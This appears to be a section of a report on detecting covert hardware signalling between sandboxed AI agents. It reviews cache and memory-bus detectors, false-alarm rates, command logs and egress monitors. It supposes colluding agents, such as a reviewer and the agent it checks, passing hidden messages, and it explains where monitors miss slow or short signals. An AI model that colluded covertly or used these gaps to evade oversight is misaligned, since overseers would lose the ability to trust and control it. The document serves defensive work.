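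## Can covert signalling be detected?

Partitioning and noise limit what two agents can send each other, but they don't show an operator whether any agent has tried. To detect an attempt, the operator can leave the hardware shared and look for signs of a message in the hardware's activity and in the agent's own record. On the hardware, a sender has to slow the receiver in some pattern, which may differ from the slowdowns caused by ordinary competition. The agent's record is useful because a model has to write and run a program to put load on a cache, and the operator can keep a copy of that program.

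Hardware detectors are good at spotting fast channels in laboratory tests. False alarms are the main obstacle to using them on thousands of agents, nearly all of which are probably doing nothing wrong.

### Reading a bit overwrites it

*Understanding Contention-Based Channels and Using Them for Defense* (Hunger, Kazdagli and colleagues, 2015) compares a shared part such as a cache to a bucket. A program can fill the bucket with its own water, which displaces whatever was there, or check whether its own water is still there. The check reveals nothing unless the program filled the bucket earlier, so a program can't read the channel without disturbing it. On a network, by contrast, an observer can time passing messages without changing them. Researchers have built network covert channels that are provably impossible to distinguish from normal traffic.

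Suppose two friendly programs exchange bits through the bucket while a third listens. The receiver reads a 0 if its water is still there and a 1 if it is gone. The listener can turn a 0 into a 1 by displacing the water, but it can't turn a 1 into a 0, because no program can put back another's water. The friendly programs therefore send each bit followed by its opposite, so a 0 becomes 01 and a 1 becomes 10. Half the time, listening turns the pair into 11, which is not a valid code. If nothing else is running, the chance that a listener escapes notice for n bits is

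(1/2)ⁿ,

or about one in 1,000 after ten bits. If the only aim is to find a listener, the friendly programs can stay quiet while one of them sends a stream of 0s. A single 1 then reveals that another program is present.

Detection is perfect in this sense, but Hunger's team had in mind a customer who rents a whole machine and wants to check that no stranger's VM is on it. Two colluding agents are both supposed to be on the host, so an operator learns nothing from evidence that both use the cache. The operator has to distinguish a message from ordinary work, which the bucket model doesn't cover. The method is more useful for checking that a host reserved for one agent has no other VMs on it.

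The team also measured how fast such channels can carry data. On a four-core desktop processor, the memory bus had a capacity of 566 kbit/s and the circuits that speed up encryption had 625 kbit/s. These figures are for ordinary processes, and capacities between full VMs were 41.7% lower on average. The set-up favoured signalling, since the team fixed each program to a chosen core and let the two programs coordinate openly beforehand. Three channels running at once carried 210 kbit/s, less than the memory bus alone, because they interfered with each other.

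On a real machine, other programs also displace data, so a 1 no longer proves that somebody is listening. This background noise slows a covert channel but also makes it harder to detect. Hunger's team tested detection with two VMs on the two threads of one core. The detector caught a listener reading at 50 kbit/s almost every time, but caught one reading at 10 kbit/s only about 40% of the time, and that is still fast enough to receive a 256-bit encryption key in about 26 milliseconds. If repeated tests were independent, five of them would catch the slower listener about 92% of the time, but each test could also raise a false alarm.

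### Telling a message from ordinary work

Alam and Sethi (2015), in *Detection of Information leakage in cloud*, addressed the harder problem of recognising a message between two VMs that are both expected. They built slow channels through processor load, the cache and the memory bus, then trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to separate these channels from ordinary activity. The classifier used when programs requested a resource, how far those times departed from a standard statistical pattern, and how much of the resource the programs used.

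| Channel | Measurements per block | Signalling missed | Ordinary activity flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor load | 5,000 | 0% | 4% |
| Processor load | 200 | 0% | 14% |
| Cache | 5,000 | 0% | 10% |
| Cache | 200 | 0% | 20% |
| Memory bus | 5,000 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Memory bus | 200 | 4% | 16% |

The classifier missed very little, but it flagged a lot of innocent activity, especially when it had less data. The results probably overstate its accuracy. Alam and Sethi used their own small test system instead of a public cloud, and tested only the channels they had trained on. They also repeated some samples to get enough data, which inflates the score if the same sample appears in both the training and the test data.

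Most newer detectors use performance counters, circuits in the processor that count events such as failed attempts to find data in a cache. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes the usual steps. The detector reads the counters at regular intervals, calculates features such as the share of cache lookups that fail, and passes them to a classifier. If the classifier flags the pattern as suspicious, the system responds.

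Reported accuracy is often very high. *From Hypervisor to Container*, a survey of cloud security by Baviskar, R and Nath (2026), gives a range of 78% to 99.51% for software detectors of cache attacks. The best of them still reached 99.44% under heavy load. *WaitWatcher & WaitGuard* reports over 99.9% on a heavily loaded system, but only for a family of attacks in which the two programs share memory. Cloud providers usually prevent such sharing between VMs.

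These figures mostly come from tests on side channels. Some detectors look for the exchange itself, which suits cooperating agents better. *CC-Hunter* (2014) searches for recurring patterns of conflict on the memory bus, in the cache and in the circuit that performs division. It raised no false alarms in its developers' tests. *Cyclone* (Harris, Wei and colleagues, 2019) looks for cycles in which one program displaces another's data from the cache and the second then displaces the first's. A leak through the cache requires a complete cycle, which fits the bucket model. *Towards a Better Indicator for Cache Timing Channels* (2019) found that the amount of cache each program occupies is a stronger sign of a channel than the number of failed lookups. But busy programs displace each other's data all the time, so the important test would be on a host with hundreds of sandboxes.

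Counter-based detectors have performed worse in independent tests. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, reviewed 48 papers on them and found only three that measured the slowdown properly. Of the detectors whose code Kosasih obtained, only two worked, and both performed far worse than the best published figures. One missed 13.9% of attacks and raised no false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs. The other missed 15.7% and flagged half of the harmless runs.

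Kosasih also built a detector that made no errors in the same kind of test when it read the counters ten times a second. The detector slowed a file-compression program running on all the processor's threads by 17.2% and needed up to 300 milliseconds to detect an attack. In that time, the 2017 cache channel on EC2 could have carried over 100,000 bits, or more than 400 encryption keys. Reading the counters 100 times a second cut the delay to 100 milliseconds, but the detector then missed 43% of attacks because each reading covered too little of a program's activity.

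Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Can We Really Detect Cache Side-Channel Attacks by Monitoring Performance Counters?* that such detection is "not yet ready for real-world deployment". They found that some attacks cause no statistically significant change in the counters.

### False alarms when signalling is rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when signalling is rare. Suppose one sandbox in 10,000 is signalling, and a detector flags 99% of the sandboxes that signal and 1% of those that don't. Among 10,000 sandboxes, it will probably flag the one that is signalling, along with about 100 others, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

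In general, if a share p of sandboxes is signalling, and the detector has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

ph/(ph + (1 − p)f).

The next table applies this to several detectors, again with one sandbox in 10,000 signalling.

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and Sethi, cache, blocks of 200 | 100% | 20% | About 2,000 |
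| Alam and Sethi, cache, blocks of 5,000 | 100% | 10% | About 1,000 |
| A cache-attack detector in Baviskar and colleagues | 100% | 7.4% | About 740 |
| The example above | 99% | 1% | About 100 |
| A much better detector | 99% | 0.01% | About 1 |

One unit of DeepSeek's system runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once. At the rates in the example, 38 of them would be signalling, and each check of the whole system would produce about 3,800 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about 320 hours to review them all.

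You can't see this problem from accuracy alone, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these sandboxes correctly. A small test can't rule the problem out either. Zero false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean about 30 false alarms for each real one.

The ratio of false alarms to real ones depends heavily on the share of agents that signal, which is unknown. If an operator had reason to suspect a group in which one sandbox in 100 was signalling, the detector in the example would raise only about one false alarm for each real one. Monitoring is therefore more useful for a few important agents, such as reviewers and the agents whose work they check, than for everything in a data centre.

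### The agent's own record

An operator can log every command an agent issues and every program it writes, because these pass through the harness. Counters show only that a program used the cache in an unusual way, but the log may show why. A program that repeatedly times its own memory accesses makes sense if the agent's task is to speed up some software, but is much harder to explain if the task is to edit a document.

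OpenAI's October result shows that some agents can signal through hardware when told to, so an operator has reason to look for programs that do this. It is unclear how reliably a reviewer would find them, since there seem to be no published error rates for this kind of check. Agents also run a lot of software they didn't write. The log records that an agent ran such a program, but not everything the program did.

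The log is probably most useful as a second check on hardware alarms. Suppose a review of the log also has a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's. The review would clear about 99 of the 100 false alarms in the example, so roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because an innocent performance test could trigger the detector and also look suspicious in the log.

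### Monitoring what agents send out

A related defence inspects the messages agents send rather than the hardware they share. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an agent's outgoing text, images and audio. It removes invisible characters, puts text into a standard form, and can slightly alter images and sound to destroy hidden data. It also gives each destination an allowance of suspicious bits, which refills at a set rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor can delay or block further suspicious messages.

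Metere tested the monitor with 15 ways of hiding data. With every defence switched on, 14 carried no measurable information. The fifteenth used the overall brightness of images, which the monitor could only limit to 3 bits per image. Under the default settings, several defences only record what they find, and the capacity of the text channels fell by 60.2% on average. The monitor still flagged every test message that got through. These are good results against known methods, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar methods because Metere designed both the monitor and the tests.

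In Millen's terms, this monitor mostly defends against information hiding in permitted messages. Two agents that signal through a cache send nothing through the checkpoint, and Metere assumes that the host is secure. If a secret crossed from one VM to another, the monitor could still limit how much of it the second agent could hide in messages to the outside world.

Some ways of hiding data in text are statistically undetectable by design, so Metere doesn't rely mainly on detection. Instead, the monitor is meant to destroy hidden data whether or not it has detected any. Partitioning hardware likewise blocks a signal without having to identify it.

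### Detection or prevention

Baviskar and colleagues point out that software detectors can act only after a leak has begun. This matters little for a large model's weights, which would take about 18 days to send at 362 kbit/s. But a 10-bit message at that rate takes about 28 microseconds, far less than any of the measured detection times. For short messages, an operator can instead delay the consequences, for example by checking both agents' activity before a reviewer's approval takes effect.

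The response to an alarm should also allow for mistakes. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector built into the Linux kernel. When a program is suspected, the kernel restricts the processor resources it may use, or switches on security fixes for that program alone, but never stops it. Some of these fixes can slow certain work by up to 30%, so applying them only to suspects saves a lot of computing power. An operator of agents could similarly move a suspect to another host, which would end any channel through the old host's hardware. An innocent agent would lose little more than the time the move took, which is much better than shutting down 3,800 innocent agents after every check.

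Detection can slow programs more than partitioning the cache does. Baviskar and colleagues cite one detector that slows programs by 0.49% to 3.58%, but Kosasih's detector slowed them by far more. In the *Time Protection* tests, most programs slowed by less than 2% when given half of a partitioned cache. When a host runs only a few groups of agents, partitioning may therefore use no more capacity than monitoring, and it doesn't depend on recognising a signal. Monitoring is the better option when a host runs hundreds of microVMs, which are too many to partition, but ordinary activity is also most likely to cause detection errors on such crowded hosts.

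Baviskar and colleagues recommend partitioning to contain leaks and monitoring to catch what remains. For agents, the choice between separation and monitoring can depend on how much harm an undetected message would do. A coding agent and its reviewer are worth putting on separate hosts. Agents that already work together can share a monitored host, since an undetected message between them would do much less harm.
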